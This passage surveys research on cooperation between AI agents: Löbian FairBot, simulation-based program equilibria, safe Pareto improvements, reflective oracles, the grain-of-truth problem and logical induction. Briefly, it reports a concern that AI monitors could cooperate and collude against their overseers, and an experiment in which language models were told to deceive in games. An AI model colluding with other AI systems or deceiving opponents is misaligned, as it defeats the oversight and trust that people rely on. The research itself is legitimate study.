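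If a PrudentBot with the same limit k for both tests cooperates with FairBotₖ, then the proof system can prove, in about k symbols, that no proof of about k symbols leads to a contradiction. Whether such short consistency proofs exist is an open question in logic, and PrudentBot's cooperation with itself also depends on it. The bounded theorem therefore works for FairBot but has not yet been shown to work for PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues compared twelve programs and determined the outcome for 69 of the 78 pairings, which include each program against itself. The other nine depend on questions of this kind, as does the match between CUPOD and CIMCIC.

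The Lean code took about two months to write and contains around 11,000 theorems and lemmas. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it, while the human researchers designed the definitions and statements. Because Lean checks the proofs, a reader who trusts Lean and its logic library needs to inspect only ten definitions to know what the results mean. In a separate 2026 project, A. M. Berns formalized the original modal agents, whose searches have no limit.

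### How large must the limit be?

The bounded theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but does not give its value. Levine made this the first problem, MAIS-01, in his collection. If a system proves □P → P in k symbols, the problem is to determine how long the shortest proof of P can be, as a function of k and the length of P. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would show how much proof search is enough for cooperation. Levine suggests starting with a weak proof system and two fully written-out programs, tabulating the smallest limit at which the programs cooperate, and checking whether it grows polynomially with their length.

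Even a good answer would not make FairBot practical, because checking every string is infeasible even for short proofs. A usable version would also need a theorem prover that finds the right proof without trying every string. AI systems are now good at this, but they may miss a proof that exists, and the cooperation theorem assumes a complete search.

### Cooperation by simulation

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a different solution in his 2019 article *Robust Program Equilibrium*. His program cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

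Suppose two copies meet and ε is 0.05. The first program usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. At each level, the program has a 5 percent chance of cooperating outright, which ends the chain. The chance that the chain goes on for more than 100 levels is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, and the average number of levels is 20. The simulation therefore halts with probability 1. The program at the deepest level cooperates and each program above copies the one below it, so the two copies always cooperate.

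With the payoffs used for FairBot, the pair is also a program equilibrium. Someone who submits DefectBot instead gets 3 points 5 percent of the time and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1.1, compared with 2 for cooperating. Defecting only occasionally does not help either. A player that cooperates one percentage point less often gains 0.01 points directly but loses 0.019 because the other program copies 95 percent of the change. The disadvantage of simulation is that DefectBot can exploit Oesterheld's program one time in twenty, while it can never exploit FairBot. But Oesterheld's program needs no formal logic and can deal with any opponent it can run.

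Simulation gets harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others, every call produces almost two further calls on average, and the process may never end. In 2025, Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer addressed this with a more general kind of simulating program. If the programs share a source of random numbers, all the simulations at a given depth can stop together. They proved that such programs can then sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz obtained by comparing source code, without requiring identical text. They also characterized which outcomes are possible without shared randomness. These include more than Oesterheld's original program allowed, but they proved that no simulation-based program can sustain all of Tennenholtz's outcomes this way.

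None of this uses Löb's theorem, but Oesterheld connected the two approaches in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). When FairBot plays against his simulating program, FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates. The simulating program then cooperates too, since it either does so outright or copies FairBot. So it is provable that if there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, then it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, both programs cooperate. Two programmers can therefore get their programs to cooperate even if one uses proofs and the other uses simulation.

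Outsiders and collaborators are hard to separate here. Oesterheld thanked Nisan Stiennon for comments on his note, and Barasz and colleagues had thanked Stiennon too. By 2025 Oesterheld and Conitzer had also published with the MIRI researcher Abram Demski, so they count as collaborators for the paper with Cooper. But their work was based in academic game theory. At Carnegie Mellon University, they proposed a research agenda on the game theory of highly advanced AI agents, with a focus on achieving cooperation.

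### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2021, Oesterheld and Conitzer also asked what people should do when they have agents play a game for them but can't predict how the agents will behave. By default, each person tells their agent to play as well as it can. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to these instructions that leaves nobody worse off, however the agents would have played the original game.

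For example, suppose two agents are bargaining over a piece of land on behalf of their owners. If both insist on having it, they will fight, and each side will lose 5. The owners could replace the fight with a harmless contest, but instruct their agents to treat it as just as bad as the fight. The game is the same from the agents' point of view, so they should insist and give way exactly as before. Each owner is then better off by 5 whenever the agents would have fought, and nothing changes in all other cases.

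The owners have to assume that agents play two games with the same structure in the same way, but they don't have to predict how often the agents will insist. They also need to see each other's instructions, because an owner whose agent no longer feared the contest would have an advantage. Open-source programs can make those instructions visible, which is the main link with FairBot, although the argument doesn't use Löb's theorem.

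### Simulated populations and language models

Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that have only partial information about each other. Each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be, and it cooperates if at least a share α of the probability falls on programs with which it would cooperate. They measured transparency on a scale from 0, where a program gets no information about its opponent, to 1, where it is told exactly which program it faces. They then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common.

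With eight programs and α = 0.8, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. For α = 0.5 the threshold was 0.14 when the signals reflected how programs behave and 0.07 when they reflected how the code is written. With α = 1, cooperation required full transparency. In every fully cooperative equilibrium at that end of the scale, both players used FairBotₖ with probability at least 1/9.

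The exact thresholds depend on which programs are chosen and on an assumption about matches that the open question in logic leaves undecided. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues don't welcome this cooperation, because they had in mind AI systems that are supposed to monitor one another. If those systems cooperated, they would be colluding against the people who rely on them.

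Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the programs. Both researchers are at the University of Washington and come from outside agent foundations. They first tested whether twelve models could read strategic code. Each model saw 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6 percent of the time, and 84.2 percent when all the names in the code were replaced with meaningless strings. Some weaker models scored below 50 percent until prompted to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40.2 to 79.7 percent.

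In the main experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for both players. It rewrote them over ten stages, each time after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results so far. At each stage the programs played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other. The researchers told some agents to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times and used the average payoffs to model which type would spread in a population. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximizers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable.

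The programs inspected each other's code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, and the agents settled on variants of Tit for Tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit for Tat needs only the history of play, and players were using it to sustain cooperation in repeated games long before anyone studied open-source games. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the one-shot game that FairBot was designed for, where there are no earlier moves to copy. The programs did not prove anything about each other, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner left open whether code written by language models could be proved safe with machine-checked proofs.

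## Reflective oracles and agents that can model their equals

FairBot bases its choices on proofs, whereas the standard model of an ideal agent uses probabilities. The ideal agent can learn to predict any computable environment, but it isn't guaranteed to learn to predict another agent like itself.

This model is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 by adding actions and rewards to Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a program could generate. An environment whose shortest program has K bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so a 10-bit environment starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. AIXI shifts weight towards the environments that best predict its observations. It always takes the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future. AIXI's predictions become accurate over time if its hypotheses include the true environment.

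But AIXI is uncomputable, partly because some of the programs it considers run forever without producing anything, and no algorithm can identify all of them. An environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing hypothesis doesn't help. If agent 1 adds agent 2's strategy to its list of hypotheses, its predictions change, and so does its own best strategy. Agent 2 must then add this new strategy to its list, which changes agent 2's best strategy, and so on. The list has to contain, from the start, the best strategies of agents that use the same list.

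More computing power does not help either. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues imagined both players as deterministic programs with unlimited computing time and access to each other's source code. If the first player will choose heads, the second can predict this and choose tails. But then the first can predict tails and choose tails too, which contradicts the assumption. Even a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any ordinary program will stop, is not enough. A machine with one can predict ordinary programs, but in general it can't predict another machine that has one.

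### The grain of truth condition

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeatedly play the same game and see each other's moves. Each player starts with a probability distribution over the others' strategies, updates it after every round, and plays a best response to it. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by switching strategies while the others keep theirs, if each player's distribution contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually follow. More precisely, for any ε > 0, the players eventually get to an ε-Nash equilibrium, where switching gains a player at most ε.

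Game theorists often assume that players will be in equilibrium. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, see no convincing reason to assume this when strategies are private. In rock, paper, scissors, a player whose opponent has usually chosen rock would naturally choose paper, but the equilibrium strategy is to pick all three equally often. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem shows how players who merely predict and respond could still end up in equilibrium, but only if they have a grain of truth.

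*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which players have a grain of truth. They play the repeated prisoner's dilemma using only strategies that cooperate until round t, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects such an opponent should cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon, and then defect. This best response has the same form, so two such players have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. If Tit for Tat is added to the list, the best response may no longer be on it. For instance, a player who has defected against Tit for Tat can win back its cooperation by cooperating while it is still defecting, and no strategy on the list does that.

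The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses of players who consider the whole class possible. John Nachbar showed that this is difficult. For games like matching pennies, he proved that no class can have all of these properties:

- Players learn to predict each other's moves.
- The class stays the same under simple changes to strategies, such as swapping the names of two actions.
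- For every randomizing strategy in the class, there is a deterministic strategy in the class that only ever takes actions to which the randomizing one gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

Suppose the first player in matching pennies follows a deterministic strategy from the class. A simple change turns it into a strategy for the second player that always chooses the opposite side. The first player would lose every round against that opponent. A player who learns to predict the opponent would not keep losing every round, so the first player's strategy does not learn to predict this one.

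### What a reflective oracle answers

Fallenstein and colleagues avoided the paradox by using randomness. Their reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can flip coins and can also consult the oracle. Each question names a program M and a fraction p between 0 and 1, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. If M is certain to stop and output either 0 or 1, the oracle O must follow two rules:

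- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with some fixed probability. M can consult the oracle, so the correct answers depend on how the oracle answers.

Let M be the contrary program from the discussion of fixed points, which asks the oracle about itself with p = 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the answer. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were greater than 1/2, the first rule would require x = 1, which makes 1 − x equal to 0. If 1 − x were less than 1/2, the second rule would require x = 0, which makes 1 − x equal to 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the oracle must give each answer with probability 1/2.

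The probability depends on p. If M queries the oracle with p = 0.3 instead, the same argument gives 1 − x = 0.3, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7.

A program can use the oracle to estimate any program's output probability, including its own, to any precision. It checks whether the probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and halves the range each time. But it can't tell when the number it checks is exactly the probability, because the oracle's answer is then random and looks like any other. This prevents the program from working out exactly what it will do and then doing something else.

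Some programs run forever without output, so the second rule is revised to require O(M, p) = 0 if M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer 1 for p below 0.3 and 0 for p above 0.5, but the rules don't determine its answer in between. In effect, it can assign the missing 0.2 to either output.

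### Why such an oracle exists

The existence proof treats the oracle as a fixed point of a procedure that revises two infinite tables. The first table gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question, and the second gives the probability that each program outputs 1. The procedure can start with any numbers, and it revises both tables as follows.

- For each question (M, p), look up M in the table of programs. If its entry is greater than p, the oracle's new entry is 1, and if it is less than p, the new entry is 0. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 is acceptable.
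- For each program, carry out a single step. If the program stops with output 0 or 1, that is its new entry. If the step is an ordinary calculation, copy the old entry of the program as it stands after the step. If the program flips a coin or consults the oracle, take the average of the old entries for the two ways it could continue, weighted by their probabilities.

If some pair of tables is an acceptable revision of itself, the first table describes a reflective oracle.

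The oracle's entry jumps from 0 to 1 when the program's entry passes p, so the fixed-point theorem for continuous functions does not apply. Kakutani's theorem handles such jumps because it covers rules that allow a set of results instead of just one, provided that the set is never empty, contains every average of its members, and includes the limits of acceptable results. At the jump, the rule allows every number from 0 to 1, which closes the gap. The tables are infinite, so Fallenstein and colleagues used Ky Fan's extension of the theorem to infinitely many dimensions. The theorem guarantees that suitable tables exist but gives no way to find them.

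### From oracle answers to Nash equilibrium

An agent whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, with expected utilities u₀ and u₁. The agent writes a program E that simulates the consequences of each action and outputs 1 with overall probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. This is greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent asks the oracle about E with p = 1/2 and takes the action the oracle returns. For example, if action 0 earns $20 (utility 1) and action 1 earns $15 (utility 0.75), the probability is 0.375 and the oracle returns 0. The agent asks one question and never runs E itself, so it always reaches a decision, even if its environment contains other agents of the same kind.

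In matching pennies, let r and s be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads, and count heads as action 1. The first player wins with probability s by choosing heads and 1 − s by choosing tails, so its program outputs 1 with probability (s − (1 − s) + 1)/2 = s. By the same calculation, the second player's program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If s were greater than 1/2, the first player would always choose heads. The second would then always choose tails, making s zero, which is a contradiction. Similar arguments rule out every case except r = s = 1/2. Both players therefore choose at random, and the randomness comes from the oracle rather than from coin flips of their own.

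Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. They saw this as a foundation for game theory in which agents treat other players as part of the environment, like rocks or clouds, whereas the classical theory needs a list of the players. Conversely, if each of n questions is about a program that consults the oracle at most B times, and only about those n questions, then one can construct a game with n(2B + 1) players whose equilibria give valid answers.

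Unlike FairBot, these agents always defect in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The oracle's answers always lead them to do so, and they get 1 point each. The agents follow causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes, so they treat the opponent's choice as fixed when they compare their own actions, even though they can predict each other perfectly.

### Solving the grain of truth problem

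Jan Leike, then at the Australian National University, and two coauthors at MIRI applied reflective oracles to agents that keep acting and learning. They considered the class of all environments that a program with access to one particular reflective oracle can generate, and showed that the best agents for these environments belong to the same class.

1. An ordinary program may run forever and so fail to give complete predictions. The oracle completes them by assigning the missing probability to one of the possible outputs.
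2. An agent's overall prediction is a weighted average over all the environments in the class. A program with access to the oracle can generate this average, so it belongs to the class too.
3. For any environment in the class, a program with the oracle can act optimally. It can estimate the value of each action as precisely as it likes, but estimates never show whether two values are exactly equal. It therefore lets the oracle compare them, as in the one-shot case, and if there is a tie either answer is fine.
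4. Together, these steps show that a program with the oracle can act optimally given its own uncertainty about the environment. Environments that contain such agents are therefore in the class, and each agent gives them positive probability.

The class also contains all computable strategies. It avoids Nachbar's result because it lacks the third property listed above. Wyeth and colleagues give the example of a strategy that in round t queries the oracle about what the t-th program would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic program is the t-th program for some t, and in that round it takes an action that this strategy never takes there. Every strategy has a deterministic best response, but that response may lie outside the class.

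Dean Foster and Peyton Young had found another obstacle. When a small random number is added to each payoff in matching pennies, the two actions almost never have exactly the same value. Rational players then have no reason to randomize, and as soon as they can predict each other, one of them is making a mistake. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the class contains only countably many environments, so it can't include arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. They add that the oracle can make the two values exactly equal through the probability it assigns for programs that never stop. The two results are therefore consistent, but this depends heavily on the oracle, which has to produce exact ties that real players could hardly count on.

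### What limit-computability provides

Leike and colleagues also proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means that, for each answer, an algorithm can make successive guesses that converge to the correct probability, although nobody can tell how close any particular guess is.

Their algorithm builds the oracle in stages. At stage k it considers only the first k questions and rounds each answer probability to a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks whether the answers are consistent with what the programs have done so far. If they are, it adds another question and refines the existing answers slightly. If no refinement is consistent, it goes back and changes an earlier choice. Each stage has only finitely many options, so each answer converges.

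The algorithm is impractical. At stage 10 there are already 1,025¹⁰ possible sets of answers, more than 10³⁰, and a set that passes the check at one stage may fail it at the next. Leike and colleagues thought the result suggested that practical methods could be derived from it, but limit-computability alone doesn't bound the time needed. Logical inductors, by contrast, are computable at every step.

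Limit-computability shows that the idealization is milder than it looks. Optimal agents with a suitable reflective oracle are limit-computable, although they also consider environments that contain their equals, while AIXI is not. The result also shows that reflective oracles cannot decide whether programs stop. If they could, a program could calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that the limit-computable oracle answers 1 to a question about that program, without asking the question, and then do the opposite. The program's output would be deterministic, so the oracle would have to answer 0 or 1 with certainty. An error of less than 1/3 is small enough to tell these apart, so the program would contradict the oracle, which is impossible.

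### When the players don't know the game

A grain of truth is not enough if players also have to learn what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues again use matching pennies. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always chooses heads. The first player wins two rounds out of three but could win every round by always choosing heads. The second wins one round out of three but could win every round by choosing the opposite of the first player's pattern. Each player's behaviour can still be optimal under a starting distribution that gives positive probability to the truth. Under that distribution, the player believes that any departure from its routine will very probably lead to zero reward forever. It therefore never departs from the routine and never discovers that the belief is false.

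Thompson sampling solves this problem. Every so often, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities and follows the best strategy for that environment for a while. This leads it to try actions that an ordinary Bayesian agent would avoid. In any computable game with any number of players, if all players use Thompson sampling over the class, the probability that each is within ε of its best response approaches 1, even if they start out unaware that other players exist. Leike proved the multi-agent results in a doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

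The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it compares the agent's prospects only with the best that is still possible at that point. An agent can therefore meet it even after making an irreversible mistake while exploring. The players also learn to respond well only to situations that actually arise.

### Completing the 2016 proof

Two of Cole Wyeth's coauthors, Leike and Jessica Taylor, had also worked on the 2016 paper. Leike had since moved to Anthropic and Taylor to the Median Group. Another coauthor, Hutter, of Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, had written several earlier papers with Leike. Wyeth, of the University of Waterloo, was new to this line of work. Their history of the problem mentions no progress between the 2016 paper and their own.

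They found that the 2016 paper had not properly stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which players know the game and do not use Thompson sampling. Leike and colleagues had said that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applied immediately, but had not constructed the class of strategies it needs. They had also wrongly claimed that every player must know that the others are Bayesian.

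Wyeth and colleagues supplied the missing construction. The difficult part was defining a single strategy that represents a player's uncertainty about all strategies in the class. Some natural weights, including 2⁻ᴷ, do not add up to 1, so the weighted average is not a complete strategy. Their program solves this by using its own source code to query the oracle about its own completed predictions, so it does not have to simulate itself. The resulting theorem covers any computable repeated game, so in matching pennies two players who merely predict and respond approach an equilibrium. If they care almost only about the next round, each chooses heads about half the time. Wyeth and colleagues also extended reflective oracles from programs that output 0 or 1 to programs with any finite number of possible outputs, which makes it easier to model players with different sets of actions.

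In 2023, Elliot Catt, Hutter and others proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future behaviour instead of planning far ahead, and picks the action that looks best if it goes on to behave as predicted. Their proof that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI assumed that the agent's own strategy was among those it considered possible, but they had not found a class of strategies for which this was true. Wyeth et al. and Meulemans et al. both later used reflective oracles to construct one. The proof also depends on a condition about how well the agent predicts the results of unusual actions, which nobody has shown to hold for any class.

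### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues extended the work on reflective oracles to a new kind of agent, one that is included in its own model of the world. Twelve of the thirteen authors appear to be outsiders. They work in Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, and some also work at institutions such as Mila, ETH Zürich and the Santa Fe Institute. The other author is Hutter, who counts as a collaborator.

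AIXI models its environment but not itself. An embedded agent instead considers possible "universes" that include both its environment and its own behaviour, and uses one model to predict what it will observe and what it will do. Its own actions can therefore be evidence about other agents, especially similar ones. The weights 2⁻ᴷ encourage this because a universe with two copies of the same program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs.

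This changes what happens in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an agent plays against a copy of itself, with the payoffs used for FairBot, and believes that the copy will make the same choice with probability q. It expects 2q points if it cooperates and q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q if it defects, so it cooperates if q is greater than 3/4. The agent is using evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what one would learn from taking it. Such agents can cooperate without reading each other's source code, but they lack FairBot's safety guarantee. An agent that overestimates its similarity to its opponent may cooperate and get 0.

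Meulemans and colleagues proved that embedded agents with a grain of truth approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs and never observes anything that contradicts them. This condition is very weak in games where the agents also have to learn the rewards. Any combination of deterministic strategies can satisfy it if the agents are sufficiently pessimistic about everything they don't try, as in the matching pennies example. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that adapting methods such as Thompson sampling to embedded agents might help, but they leave this to future work.

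Meulemans and colleagues used two constructions to show that embedded agents can have a grain of truth. One is a straightforward adaptation of reflective oracles. The other is new and uses a "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that averages over all programs that can consult that same predictor. The programs consult it through an oracle that answers questions about the predictor, not about individual programs. The definition is circular, like that of a reflective oracle, but they proved that a consistent solution exists. They did not establish whether it is unique.

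| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| **Question it answers** | Does program M output 1 with probability greater than p? | After these observations, does the predictor give the next bit a probability greater than p? |
| **Programs that never stop** | The oracle assigns their missing probability arbitrarily | Their missing probability is left out |
| **Starting weights** | Agents may use different ones | All agents must use the same ones |
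| **Consultations** | Unlimited | Limited for each bit of output |
| **Planning** | Over the whole future | A limited number of steps ahead |

The new construction is closer to Solomonoff's theory because it doesn't fill in predictions for programs that produce none. It is also closer to machine learning, where researchers train a predictor instead of obtaining answers about arbitrary programs. But it can't support agents that plan over the whole future, so Meulemans and colleagues present it as an alternative to reflective oracles, not a replacement.

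### Must everyone share one oracle?

All of these results about convergence between equals assume that the players consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to see how anyone could justify it for people.

The objection is serious because different oracles can select different equilibria. Suppose two approaching drivers must each choose a side of the road. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. One reflective oracle makes both drivers keep left, and another makes both keep right. If each driver consults a different oracle, they crash, even though each oracle is consistent about drivers who use it. Players who share an oracle have therefore already agreed on which equilibrium to play. Limit-computability does not remove this problem. Two players could arrive at the same oracle by running the same search in the same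 order, but they would first have to agree on the search.

How serious this objection is depends on the opponent. The class includes every computable opponent whichever reflective oracle is used, so an agent with a private oracle can still learn to predict ordinary programs. It can also use that oracle to model itself, as Self-AIXI does. Wyeth and colleagues note that convergence should still hold if the environment does not use an oracle, as long as it belongs to the class. The objection applies when the opponent is equally powerful and consults a different oracle, which is the case for which Fallenstein and colleagues invented reflective oracles. The opponent's strategy may then lie outside the class.

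Wyeth and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that a shared oracle might reasonably model members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Copies of the same AI model may be a better example, because they actually share a predictor. Meulemans and colleagues mention such copies as a natural source of similarity between agents. But their new construction requires agents to share their starting weights as well as the oracle, which makes the sharing harder to explain in general. Neither paper explains how agents built separately by different people could come to share an oracle.

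## How a logical inductor assigns probabilities to unproved statements

Unlike a reflective oracle, a logical inductor is computable. It assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities each day, while a slower process searches for proofs. Its uncertainty is logical, meaning it comes from unfinished calculations rather than missing information about the world.

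### Why probability theory demands certainty

Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who has not calculated the digit might reasonably give this a probability of 10 percent, but the laws of probability do not allow it. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, the statement is a theorem, and a theorem follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain about the digit as well. If the digit is not a 7, a similar argument shows that the probability must be 0. I. J. Good had recognized this problem by 1950.

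Logicians call an assignment of probabilities coherent if every theorem gets probability 1 and the probability that either of two mutually exclusive statements is true is the sum of their probabilities. No program can calculate a coherent assignment for Peano Arithmetic. In 2012 Abram Demski proposed programs whose probabilities approach a coherent assignment over time, but such a program can still be useless. For example, it could assign probability 1 to both "this calculation outputs 0" and "this calculation outputs 1" until the calculation finishes, and only then correct these probabilities.

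Researchers wanted reasonable probabilities before the calculation finishes. They should respect logical relationships, so the probabilities of two mutually exclusive statements never add up to more than 100 percent. Where no better method is available, they should also match how often similar statements are true. For example, the claim that a particular uncomputed digit of π is 7 should get 10 percent.

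### Two partial results from 2016

Two papers from April 2016 each dealt with one of these requirements. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, concentrated on logical relationships. Let Mₙ(φ) be the probability that a program gives to φ at stage n. They called the program inductively coherent if it meets three conditions, where the sequences are any that a program can write out in polynomial time:

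- The probability of a contradiction approaches 0.
- If each statement in a sequence provably implies the next, the probabilities Mₙ(φₙ) converge.
- If, for every n, it is provable that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) approaches 1.

The third condition implies that if every φₙ is a theorem, Mₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, even if the proofs of the later theorems are far too long to find by stage n. To see why, let ψₙ and χₙ both be the false statement 0 = 1. Exactly one of the three statements is then true, so their probabilities must approach a total of 1. The probability of 0 = 1 approaches 0, so Mₙ(φₙ) must approach 1.

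The algorithm in *Inductive Coherence* runs random programs and reads their output as lists of claims. It accepts a list unless it finds a contradiction with the axioms and the lists it has already accepted. A statement's probability is the chance that it ends up among the accepted claims. But there was no known reason to expect this method to give 10 percent to the statement that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7. Garrabrant and six others had found a method that could learn such frequencies, but it was unclear how to reconcile the two approaches.

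Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, concentrated on frequencies. Their program predicts the results of large calculations by consulting a list of forecasters and checking their record on smaller ones. The difficulty is that the results take longer and longer to arrive. Suppose the forecasters have to predict the first coin toss once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and never see a result until they have made all their predictions about that coin. The best forecast is always 50 percent. The following table compares it with a gambler who always predicts heads with certainty, using the squared error of each prediction:

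| Coins so far | Predictions | Total error of "50 percent" | Total error of "heads" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tails | 111 | 27.75 | 111 |
| Then heads | 1,111 | 277.75 | 111 |
| Then tails | 11,111 | 2,777.75 | 10,111 |

The gambler takes the lead whenever the latest coin lands heads, because that coin outweighs all the earlier ones together, so comparing total error never shows which forecaster is better. The paper's algorithm, EvOp, avoids this by comparing two forecasters only on a subset of predictions, each made after the result of the previous one was known, so that each coin counts only once. If some forecaster on the list is optimal, EvOp's predictions approach that forecaster's. However, convergence can be extremely slow, and EvOp doesn't ensure that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

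The two methods were hard to combine because they reward different things. *Inductive Coherence* keeps lists of claims that avoid contradiction, but does not favour lists whose claims are true at the right frequency. EvOp scores forecasters on accuracy, so a forecaster gains nothing by pointing out that two probabilities are inconsistent. Logical induction, which came later that year, replaces the forecasters with traders, who can profit from any mistake in the probabilities, whether an inconsistency or a wrong frequency.

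### The logical induction criterion

The logical induction framework has four parts.

The **deductive process** is a program that produces a growing list of proved statements. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano Arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

On day n, each statement φ has a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1, which is also its probability. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Anyone can buy or sell shares at the current price.

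A **trader** is a program that outputs a rule each day for how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. An efficient trader must output the rule for day n in time polynomial in n. The orders must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump in the order.

A trader's orders must vary continuously with prices because statements can refer to their own prices. Let χ be the statement "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". At any price below 50 cents, χ is true and a share is worth $1, so a trader would buy. At 50 cents or more, χ is false and the trader would sell. If the trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling, it would trade at every price, but if its orders vary continuously, there must be a price at which it neither buys nor sells.

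Many shares stay unresolved for a long time, and some forever, so the definition needs a way to value them. A "world" labels every statement true or false. It is plausible on day n if its labels agree with everything proved so far and follow the rules for logical words such as "and", "or" and "not". A trader's holdings have a "plausible value" in each plausible world. This value is the trader's cash, plus $1 for each share it owns in a statement that world labels true, minus $1 for each share it has sold short in such a statement.

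For example, suppose Peano Arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither statement alone. A trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the proof of "φ or ψ" appears, at least one statement is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader has gained at least $5, although neither φ nor ψ will ever be settled.

A trader exploits the market if the values of its holdings, across all days and all worlds plausible on those days, are bounded below but not above. Such a trader risks only a fixed amount but can gain without limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

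### Comparison with a Dutch book

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had defended the ordinary laws of probability with a similar argument. If someone's probabilities break these laws, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. As Ellery Eells pointed out, a bookmaker can also construct a Dutch book by knowing just one logical fact that the other person does not. To be safe from every Dutch book, a person would have to know every logical truth, which is too much to expect of a reasoner with limited time.

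The logical induction criterion relaxes the ban on Dutch books in two ways. It considers only bookmakers that run in polynomial time, and it allows any finite loss. It is stricter in another respect, because a Dutch book must guarantee a profit, whereas a trader exploits the market if its risk is limited and its plausible gains are unlimited.

### A price mismatch

Suppose a share in a statement costs 40 cents and a share in its negation costs 50 cents. A trader can buy one of each for 90 cents. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so the shares are together worth $1 in every plausible world, and the trader gains 10 cents without knowing anything about the statement.

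This strategy becomes continuous if the size of the order depends on the mismatch. If the two prices add up to s, the trader buys 1 − s shares of each, or sells if 1 − s is negative. The shares cost s(1 − s) and are worth 1 − s, so the profit is (1 − s)². When s is 0.9, the trader buys a tenth of a share of each for 9 cents in total and gains 1 cent.

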